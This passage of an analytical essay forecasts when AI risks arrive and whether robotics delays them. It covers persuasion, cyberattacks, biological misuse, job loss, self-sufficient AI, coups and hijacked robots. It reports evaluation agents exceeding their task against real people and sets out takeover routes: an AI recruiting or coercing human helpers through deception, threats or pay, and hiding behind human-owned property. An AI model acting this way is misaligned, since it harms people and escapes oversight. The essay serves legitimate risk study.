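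AI agents also reached real systems without authorisation in 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. It was one of several such cases across the industry. The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attacks have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, although the term "AI-assisted" does not specify how much of the work AI did.

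A ten-year delay in robots would not change the date of this risk. The capability date has already passed for small, weakly defended networks. For well-monitored organisations, it depends on how quickly defenders find and repair weaknesses compared with how quickly attackers get better models.

### Mass persuasion

A persuasion campaign is information work until someone votes, donates or signs something. That last step may be physical, but the persuaded person does it.

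In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the position again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

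AI shifted opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of human persuaders did worse:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

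The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from speed and volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up, so a dishonest campaign would lose little by ignoring accuracy.

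The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation. A campaign might limit this fading by talking to people just before an election, or repeatedly, but the experiments didn't test whether repetition works.

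The main practical difference between AI and human campaigners is scale. Talking to 10 million voters for 14 minutes each would take nearly 1,200 canvassers a year of full-time work (2.3 million hours). AI could hold those conversations in a few days, if 10 million people agreed to have them. That is a big assumption, because these participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long exchanges are hard to reproduce outside the study. They also note that the number of people a campaign reaches can matter more than how persuasive each contact is.

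A ten-year delay in robotics would not change the date of this risk either. If people turn out to be more persuasive face to face, a campaign can hire them, as campaigns do now. The same findings bear on other risks, because an AI system that persuades well might recruit people to carry out physical steps. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is very weak evidence that someone would do dangerous or illegal work for a stranger.

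### Biological misuse

Biological misuse may take more than a willing person. Much of the planning is information work, but someone also has to carry out skilled laboratory procedures. These depend on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely find written down. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the need for this knowledge as historically one of the main safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Experts already have it, so the date to forecast is when AI would let people without it do the same work.

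Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could supply the missing skill. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience each had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that model parts of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off.

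Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish. At the actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

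AI seems to help novices more with tasks on a screen than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as those with only the internet. This ratio and the laboratory ratio come from different people, models and measures, so the gap between them is imprecise, but it supports forecasting planning and laboratory work separately.

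The trial can't show what novices could do with the models of late 2026. Participants with AI used models from mid-2025 after only four hours of training, and 40% of them never uploaded a photograph of their work for the AI to assess. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to learn by watching. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to AI that can operate laboratory equipment. However, they supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, so succeeding in the trial was easier than completing a whole project.

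AISI is more worried. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that in the institute's own studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. Novices using AI were also almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one kind of sensitive experiment as people with only the internet. The finding about plans fits the evidence from digital tasks. The finding about laboratory work doesn't necessarily contradict Hong and colleagues, because a study can show that novices succeed with AI without measuring how much AI improves their chances. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that few public studies have tried to measure this in real laboratories.

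Automated laboratories could remove the need for manual skill. In a *cloud laboratory*, a customer specifies an experiment through software and machines at the laboratory carry it out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) finds that these laboratories suit procedures built from standard operations, and are much less suitable for work that requires custom equipment, improvisation or hands-on expertise. Because cloud laboratories use specialised machines, they could improve while general-purpose robots still struggle with household tasks.

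*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) warns that the automation that helps legitimate researchers also makes misuse easier, and that current biosecurity policy doesn't address this. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends that an independent system screen orders from AI agents before a cloud laboratory fills them. It adds that screening may not be enough if people can send the same orders to unregulated equipment. The date when automated laboratories become dangerous therefore depends on screening as well as on what the machines can do.

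Because either human hands or machines will do, the forecaster takes the earlier of the two dates for the physical work:

*T* = max(*I*, min(*H*, *A*))

*H* is the date when AI can help a novice do the laboratory work, and *A* is the date when automated laboratories can do it and would accept the order. The table uses invented dates and assumes that the information part is ready in 2028.

| Novices with AI's help (*H*) | Automated laboratories (*A*) | Date of the risk | Date if *A* is ten years later |
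|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 2038 | 2035 | 2035 | 2038 |
| 2060 | 2035 | 2035 | 2045 |

A ten-year delay to laboratory automation could therefore push the date back by anywhere from zero to ten years, depending on how quickly AI can teach manual skill. Hong and colleagues' interval is too wide to settle that. A delay only to general-purpose robots would matter less, unless automated laboratories need the same dexterity for the steps they now handle badly.

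### Loss of office work

Employers can hire fewer people for jobs done entirely at a computer once software does the tasks well enough, without waiting for robots. The evidence for 2026 suggests that employers are hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about whether AI is the cause.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign of widespread job losses in records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

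Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mostly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to assist with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

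Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work explains the decline in junior hiring better than AI does. Working from home makes inexperienced staff harder to supervise and train. It is also most common in the occupations that AI affects, and the two kinds of exposure have a correlation of 0.77. The researchers used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries, covering 2017 to 2025. High exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires when each was considered separately. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

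The timing is also evidence against AI as the original cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Joshua Mask's research, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), found lower earnings for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

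Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. But it remains when they control for remote work, and a change that began during the pandemic doesn't easily explain why the gap was still widening in 2026. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, don't rule out large effects of AI on jobs.

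Both explanations could be partly right. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work split junior jobs into machine-readable tasks, which would make those jobs easier to automate later. Employers' own accounts suggest that AI's effect has been modest so far. In NACE's *The Impact of AI on the Early Career Labor Market*, just over a quarter of surveyed employers say AI has reduced the need for tasks that entry-level workers used to do. AI is probably contributing to the decline in junior hiring, but none of these studies reliably estimates how much.

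They also don't give a date for large-scale job losses. That date depends heavily on the success rate employers require, as Mertens and colleagues' projections for text-based tasks showed.

Ten more years without robots would not change when job losses start in purely computer-based work. In jobs that mix desk work with physical tasks, an employer who can automate only the desk work would still need people on site, though perhaps fewer. The delay would also give displaced office workers another decade to move into physical jobs. Both effects would reduce the harm from job losses, unless so many people moved that wages in physical jobs fell too.

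## Risks whose dates depend on robots

An AI system that hacks or persuades can rely on people for physical work. But if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to replace a failed transformer at the power station that supplies it. An AI system that intends to outlive humanity therefore has to wait until robots or some other technology can do physical work without people.

### Why extinction would need self-sufficient AI

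AI Impacts published an early version of this argument. Data centres draw their electricity from a grid that people run. Their processors last about five to seven years, and only a few companies can do each step of making new ones. Much of the knowledge involved is in the heads of engineers around the world. An AI system that killed these people would also destroy itself.

A reader objected that the post overlooked obvious ways around these problems. Processors, for example, would not all fail at once. If they last six years on average and fail at a constant rate, 1% would still work after about 28 years, so an AI system that needed only a few could wait a long time for new ones. The power supply would need maintenance much sooner.

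Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, turned the argument into a milestone to forecast. She counts AI as self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. According to her post on Planned Obsolescence, robots would have to maintain the power plants and data centres. At first the AI systems could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power plants.

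Ability alone isn't enough to meet this definition. If AI could run a power plant through robots but people still did the work, the plant might fail before AI could build the robots. Cotra doubts this gap between ability and use would last more than a couple of years, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and quick to adopt new technology.

The argument assumes that the AI system has long-term goals and has to survive to pursue them. AI Impacts acknowledges that a system without such goals might not care whether it survives, and compares this to murder-suicide among people. A system might also overestimate its ability to cope alone. AI Impacts thinks it would want to test its skills first, and that people would notice an AI system practising chip manufacturing more easily than one lying about its goals. The argument also doesn't apply to a person who uses AI to make a biological weapon.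 The date of self-sufficient AI is therefore a reasonable earliest date only for extinction caused by an AI system that intends to survive and judges its own abilities well.

### Why Cotra and Lee are decades apart

Cotra's median date for self-sufficient AI is 2036 at the latest, and Lee's is around 2076, but they agree more than these dates suggest. Lee wrote on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but that it wouldn't have enough robot bodies to use them.

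In the debate with Lee, Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. Cotra argues that if AI became good enough to operate those bodies, the only question left would be how many it needed. Lee doesn't think better control would make today's bodies good enough, because their hands lack the touch and precision of human ones. But he allows that robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if they were cheap and reliable, and if someone redesigned the world's machines with, for example, bigger knobs.

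Repair is a harder problem for Cotra's view. She asks whether it would be right to extend the trend if robots had bodies as good as ours and their production doubled every year. Lee agrees that production would be predictable in that case. But if an elbow motor lasted only a week, keeping one robot working for a year would take about 52 repairs or replacements.

They also disagree about how much tacit knowledge would stand in the way. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra gives two reasons why AI could do better. Companies might already have trained it on this work because automating it is profitable, or it might learn efficiently enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

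Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that chipmakers have a strong incentive to automate, since a shortage of trained workers holds back new American factories. Lee isn't sure that replacing people would make a factory much faster. Cotra expects the pressure to come from AI companies, which want more chips than TSMC can supply. This demand is a good reason to expect automation of chip factories, but a weaker reason to expect it among the many suppliers further up the chain. Cotra's argument for automating those suppliers depends on general-purpose robots that can learn whatever tasks remain.

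Lee expects companies to stop short of that. It is usually cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the floor and have a person bring it parts, or to have a person unload a self-driving truck. Machines might then do 95% to 99% of the work while people remained essential. He therefore treats humanoid robots as the main indicator. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still hard to replace. If humanoids took over a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so.

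An AI system that learned new tasks from very little data would solve much of the tacit knowledge problem and handle many of the leftover tasks, so the debate depends heavily on when such a system arrives. Cotra acknowledged in January 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at long-term memory. Her ten-year forecast requires agents to catch up and someone to make robots that last, and she says less about making such robots than Lee does. Lee, whose median is fifty years, seems to give little weight to the possibility that AI will speed up the engineering.

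### How few people would be enough

Long before machines can do everything, AI might be able to run an economy by giving people instructions. Cotra describes workers wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras, who would need no expertise because the AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost.

They disagree about how many workers it would take. Cotra suggests that if millions of robots did most of the physical work, thousands of people might be enough. Lee first says tens of millions, then that he doesn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions. Her guess for today is that tens of millions of people keep the world's AI systems running. Suppose the number is 30 million, and machines gradually take over their work:

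| Share of the work that machines take over | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 million |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Lee points out that this calculation wrongly assumes the remaining people can be wherever the work is. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Suppose there are 100,000 such mines, substations and factories, and each needs one person on site at all hours. Covering a 168-hour week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so these sites would need 420,000 people, even if most of them had almost nothing to do.

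This number determines how much control an AI system would need over people. To keep millions of workers at their jobs, it would have to govern something like a country. If it needed only hundreds or thousands, Cotra says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. The danger could therefore rise sharply while AI still depends on people, so a forecaster should estimate when the number will fall below a million, 100,000 and 1,000. That would require a map of who does what along the whole AI supply chain, which Cotra hopes someone will make.

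### Could AI use people, or something other than robots?

A post on the blog Cold Takes argues that AI systems would be dangerous even without bodies. The post assumes an AI system that can do any job a person could do remotely. The computing power used to train such a system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could make money, recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises, and have those allies rent property and servers. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it hard to see what was happening.

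Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety research, notes that a few people have already tried to carry out what they believed were an AI system's wishes. But a few devoted followers couldn't run a chip factory. AI Impacts objects that an AI system dependent on people would need cooperation from everyone with the relevant skills worldwide, which is much harder than persuading a small group it could choose.

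This objection is weaker than it looks, because the people who maintain power lines and make chips already do it for pay, and few of them know or care who uses the electricity. An AI system that controlled a government or some large companies could go on paying them. Cotra accepts that AI might take over and keep control while people still did key physical tasks. But while it depended on those people, it couldn't kill them or treat them so badly that they stopped working. Coefficient Giving therefore calls self-sufficiency a prerequisite for a *durable* takeover. Until AI was self-sufficient, workers could still undo the takeover by refusing to cooperate, though it would be difficult to organise a strike against a system that reads everyone's messages.

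People could also help AI become independent of them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI far more capable than any human to come before good robots. The AI would then hire millions of unskilled workers, coach them through their phones and convert car factories to make robots. He and his colleagues estimated that this could happen about five times as fast as the American economy converted to war production in the 1940s. That multiplier is little more than a guess, because it comes from comparing exceptional industrialists with ordinary ones.

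Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, doubt that very capable AI would simply "solve" robotics. They think physical work requires many different abilities, which AI will acquire gradually through training and use in the real world. If they are right, AI-directed workers would shorten the wait for robots but not eliminate it.

Cotra also considers a route without robots, in which AI systems in a data centre could direct people and machines in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take a new kind of technology and decades of work. He compares it to flight, where aircraft outperform birds in some ways but nobody can build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can also land on a branch.

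Bacteria prove that self-copying machines are possible, which is no evidence about how long it would take to design useful ones. A forecaster can include this route by taking the earlier of two dates:

*T* = max(*I*, min(*R* + *B*, *N*))

This adds *N*, the date when another technology could replace the robots, to the earlier formula for companies that install robots before the software is ready. If *N* is 2055, even a very long delay in robotics can't push the risk's date past 2055.

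### Seizing power with automated forces

People could also use robots against other people. A government normally needs soldiers and police officers to enforce its orders, which limits its power in two ways, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A government that treats its forces, or the communities they come from, too badly risks being overthrown, and the forces can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both limits, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could suppress uprisings with drones and robots built to obey.

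In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought explains why a coup doesn't require most of the army. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting each other. Plotters therefore try to make everyone expect them to win. They might capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects, the announcement starts to look true. A tenth of the military can succeed this way even if most of the rest privately prefer the old government.

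Davidson says a coup could succeed if 10% of military robots were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In a force of a million, 10% would be 100,000 robots, roughly the number of humanoid and four-legged robots that factories made in 2025. Manufacturing would therefore be a minor obstacle. The date depends much more on when robots can do a soldier's job and whether governments let them do it.

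Armies have strong reasons to let weapons operate without human control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that in an arms race, commanders will see AI as faster and possibly cheaper than human operators. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), armies also have reason to favour autonomy because an enemy can jam the link to a remotely operated weapon. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that even wars between smaller powers increase the pressure to use autonomous weapons, although armies could still require a person to approve decisions. A war could therefore lead armies to use these weapons sooner, even without any advance in robotics.

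Some of the hardware for a coup backed by robots already exists. A UN panel reported in 2021 that autonomous drones had tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya. Drones can kill people and watch a city, but holding power also means guarding buildings, searching houses and making arrests. Ground robots that could do these jobs would need many of the abilities that household robots still lack. But they wouldn't need to be self-sufficient, because human mechanics could maintain them. Those mechanics could refuse to help, but the coup may be over before the robots need servicing.

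Some other routes to power don't need robots. In what Davidson calls an *executive coup*, an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his power, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader normally needs many officials to cooperate. AI could replace some of them, or give his side better strategic advice than its opponents have. Alternatively, an attacker could seize an automated force that someone else had built. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack on such a force could give the attacker control of its weapons, not just disable them.

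The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives an estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. That figure covers several routes to a coup, so it doesn't show how much of the risk would remain if robots came late.

### The industrial explosion

An army of robots would be much more powerful if robots also built it. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a feedback loop in which robot factories make more and better robots, which then build more factories. They call the piece a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions. It has three stages:

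| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following AI's advice | A one-time rise in output of about tenfold |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Doubling times of days or weeks at the limit |

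Davidson and Hadshar get the tenfold rise by multiplying three guesses. They assume that AI would make workers twice as productive and companies three times as productive, and that former office workers would double the number of people doing manual work. The product is 12, which they round to ten. This is probably too high, because the first two gains partly overlap, and because the best companies are more productive partly due to better equipment and better workers, so advice alone wouldn't close the gap. Even a threefold rise would be enormous, though, and it wouldn't need any new robots.

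For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long machines would take to double their own number. US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If all that output were new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.

They check the result with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories within weeks, at great expense. Allowing for this, and for savings on human labour, they again estimate a doubling time of about a year. Elsewhere in the note, though,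 they say the first doublings would probably take "a few years".

That difference matters a great deal. Davidson and Hadshar expect production to get cheaper with experience, so that the growth rate itself doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase (ten doublings) would take if the growth rate rose in steps:

| Growth rate doubles after | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 3 years |
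|---|---|---|
| Every doubling | 2 years | 6 years |
| Every 3 doublings | 5.4 years | 16 years |
| Every 5 doublings | 7.5 years | 22.5 years |
| Never | 10 years | 30 years |

Lee's worry about repairs applies here too. Suppose the number of robots would double in a year if none wore out, a continuous growth rate of 0.69 a year. If each robot lasts three years on average, wear lowers that rate by 0.33, and doubling takes 1.9 years. If robots last less than about 17 months on average, the fleet shrinks because factories can't replace them as fast as they fail, so an industrial explosion requires durable robots as well as capable ones.

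Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the maximum speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines complex enough to rebuild an economy might manage something similar. They also estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids. Extending their cost trends to that number of robots gives doubling times between a few days and less than a second. No factory could double in a second, so the trends can't hold that far. One likely reason they mention is that a single type of equipment that stays expensive could hold back everything else.

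The second stage can't begin until robots can do nearly all the physical work, so a delay in robotics delays it. The first stage can begin as soon as AI is good enough at directing people. A country that reached the first stage early might gain a large industrial and military advantage while its rivals were still waiting for robots.

### Robots already in homes and on roads

An attacker might be able to take over existing robots instead of building any. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that an enemy could one day gain control of millions of civilian robots through a software update. Their count includes self-driving cars, drones, and household and warehouse machines, but not robots that a state builds for war.

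The harm depends on what the hijacked machines can do. Someone could use a hijacked drone to follow a person, or disable many cars at once to block roads. In the paper's worst case, a hostile state or an AI system outside human control attacks the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Drones and vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of fuel tanks, while other vehicles block the emergency services. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping.

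Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run artificial general intelligence. Each improvement that makes robots more useful also makes hijacking them more dangerous, because a hacked humanoid could do almost anything a person can, while a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do little damage. The paper gives no dates or probabilities. Its examples suggest that the risk will come in steps, starting with vehicles and drones, and that general-purpose robots will add to it only once people have bought large numbers of them.

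The paper's remedies include giving robots only the abilities they need, allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and adding a secure wireless link so that people can take control in an emergency. These measures conflict because an attacker could also get in through the link that lets the owner stop a robot. Alt and colleagues note that without a link, shutting down a fleet could mean visiting every warehouse, hospital and home that has one of the robots.

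It is unclear how much general-purpose robots would add to the risk of an AI takeover. *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?*, a forum post, suggests that they might add almost nothing if a superintelligent system already had many other ways to win, but it also reports finding hardly any work on the question. Robots would probably matter more to a less capable system or to a terrorist group. Coefficient Giving notes that robots able to kill world leaders or run a biology laboratory could be catastrophic long before anyone had a robot army.

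### What a delay in robotics would change

The table below applies the delay test to all these risks, using invented dates to illustrate the method. It assumes that software stays on schedule, that general-purpose robots become capable in 2036 if nothing delays them, and that another technology could replace robots in 2055. The delay also affects laboratory automation and military ground robots, but not the cars and drones already in use.

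| Risk | What sets the date | No delay | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | Software | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Cyberattacks on well-defended networks | Software | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Hijacked cars and drones | Software | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Large-scale loss of office jobs | Software and its adoption | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 |
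| Executive coup with AI in place of officials | Software and its adoption | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
| AI takeover that relies on human workers | Software | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
| Biological misuse by novices | Automated laboratories (2032) or AI coaching (2034), whichever is earlier | 2032 | 2034 | 2034 | 2034 |
| Seizure of power with automated forces | Military robots (2034) plus 2 years to deploy them | 2036 | 2041 | 2046 | 2056 |
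| Hijacked general-purpose robots | Capable robots plus 2 years of sales | 2038 | 2043 | 2048 | 2058 |
| Industrial explosion without human labour | Capable robots plus a 4-year build-out, or another technology | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 | 2055 |
| Extinction caused by AI that survives it | Capable robots plus a 4-year build-out, or another technology | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 | 2055 |

With no delay, a takeover that relies on human workers comes eight years before AI no longer needs them. A 20-year delay increases the gap to 23 years. This would give people much longer to reverse such a takeover, but throughout that time an AI system's best option for keeping control would be to coerce or deceive the people it depended on.

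## Testing task-by-task forecasts against aggregate ones

Economists face the same choice as AI forecasters. To predict inflation, they can extend the trend in the overall price index, or they can forecast food, energy and rents separately and add up the results. They find out within months which forecast was closer, so they have compared the two methods many times.

### What economists have found

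*On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009) reports that the economists Grunfeld and Griliches found two cases in which equations for the total explained more than equations for the parts. They published the finding in a 1960 article on whether aggregation is necessarily bad. The result was puzzling because it contradicted a theorem about aggregation. It also challenged the usual argument for separate forecasts, which is that detailed data contain everything in the total and more.

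One explanation is that errors in the parts can cancel out in the total. Welsch and Kuh (1974), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, studied when this makes estimates from a total more precise. It helps if the parts move together and no single part dominates. The total is also more useful when a researcher has data on only a few of the parts. They saw little reason to prefer the total when data on every part are nearly complete.

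AI forecasters have a long data series for software and almost no data for robot hands, which favours a single aggregate forecast. But information-intensive and physical tasks have not moved together so far, which probably favours separate forecasts.

Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989) extended Grunfeld and Griliches' test and applied it to employment in 40 British industries. The equation for total employment did slightly better for manufacturing alone, but the separate industry equations did much better for the whole economy. A likely reason is that manufacturing industries resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the economy. If the same is true of AI, a single trend might work well for a group of similar computer tasks and badly for a milestone that also includes physical work such as plumbing.

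Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, recommend a third method, which is to forecast the total directly but include data on the parts in the equation. The theory behind this is in Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*. Suppose a forecaster uses only past values of the total. The expected squared error is then

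E(*e*²) = E(*ν*²) + E(*w*²)

Here *ν* is the surprise nobody could have predicted, and *w* is the difference between this forecast and the best one that also uses data on the parts. If *ν* is typically 3 percentage points and *w* is typically 4, this forecast is typically wrong by 5 points (the square root of 9 + 16), and the best one is typically wrong by 3.

This assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how the parts affect the total. In practice, forecasters have to estimate those effects, and poor estimates can cancel the gain. In an earlier paper, Hendry and Hubrich found that data on the parts improved forecasts of euro-area and US inflation in some situations but not in others. A 2010 working-paper version of the later study reports gains in simulations and for US inflation before and after 1984. Forecasting the total directly can still be more accurate than adding up separate forecasts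 if the parts' behaviour and their shares of the total change faster than the total's behaviour does.

Cobb (2017), in *Joint Forecast Combination of Macroeconomic Aggregates and Their Components*, says that whether to forecast a total directly or add up forecasts of its parts "depends on the problem at hand." He proposes adjusting both forecasts until they agree. In the simplest case, where the forecaster trusts them equally, a direct forecast of 3 and separate forecasts that add up to 2 give a total of 2.5, and every part rises by a quarter. For GDP in France, Germany and the UK, this method predicted the total as accurately as standard ways of averaging forecasts, and the parts at least as well as the best single models.

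### Splitting up a guess

AI forecasters often have to guess, without the decades of data that inflation forecasters have. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether people guess better when they split a problem into parts. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked about ten quantities with known answers. Some guessed each quantity directly, while others guessed several components and multiplied them together.

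The researchers measured accuracy by the *error ratio*, which is how many times too high or too low a guess is. If the right answer is 100, guesses of 50 and 200 both have an error ratio of 2. The table gives the average error ratio for seven of the ten quantities.

| Quantity | Direct guess | Guess from components |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
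| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting improved guesses for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but made them worse for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a median gain of roughly 20-fold on the large quantities, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median gain of about fourfold, which is still large.

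Large numbers are hard to guess because people have little feeling for them. One of Armstrong's earlier papers misprinted 66.5 million as 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it. Splitting an estimate into components lets people work with numbers they understand better, but it helps only if the components are easier to guess than the whole. They were not easier for Argentine immigration, where people disagreed about each component as much as about the answer.

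The errors in the components also shouldn't all be in the same direction. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The multiple-stage fallacy involves the same kind of one-sided error.

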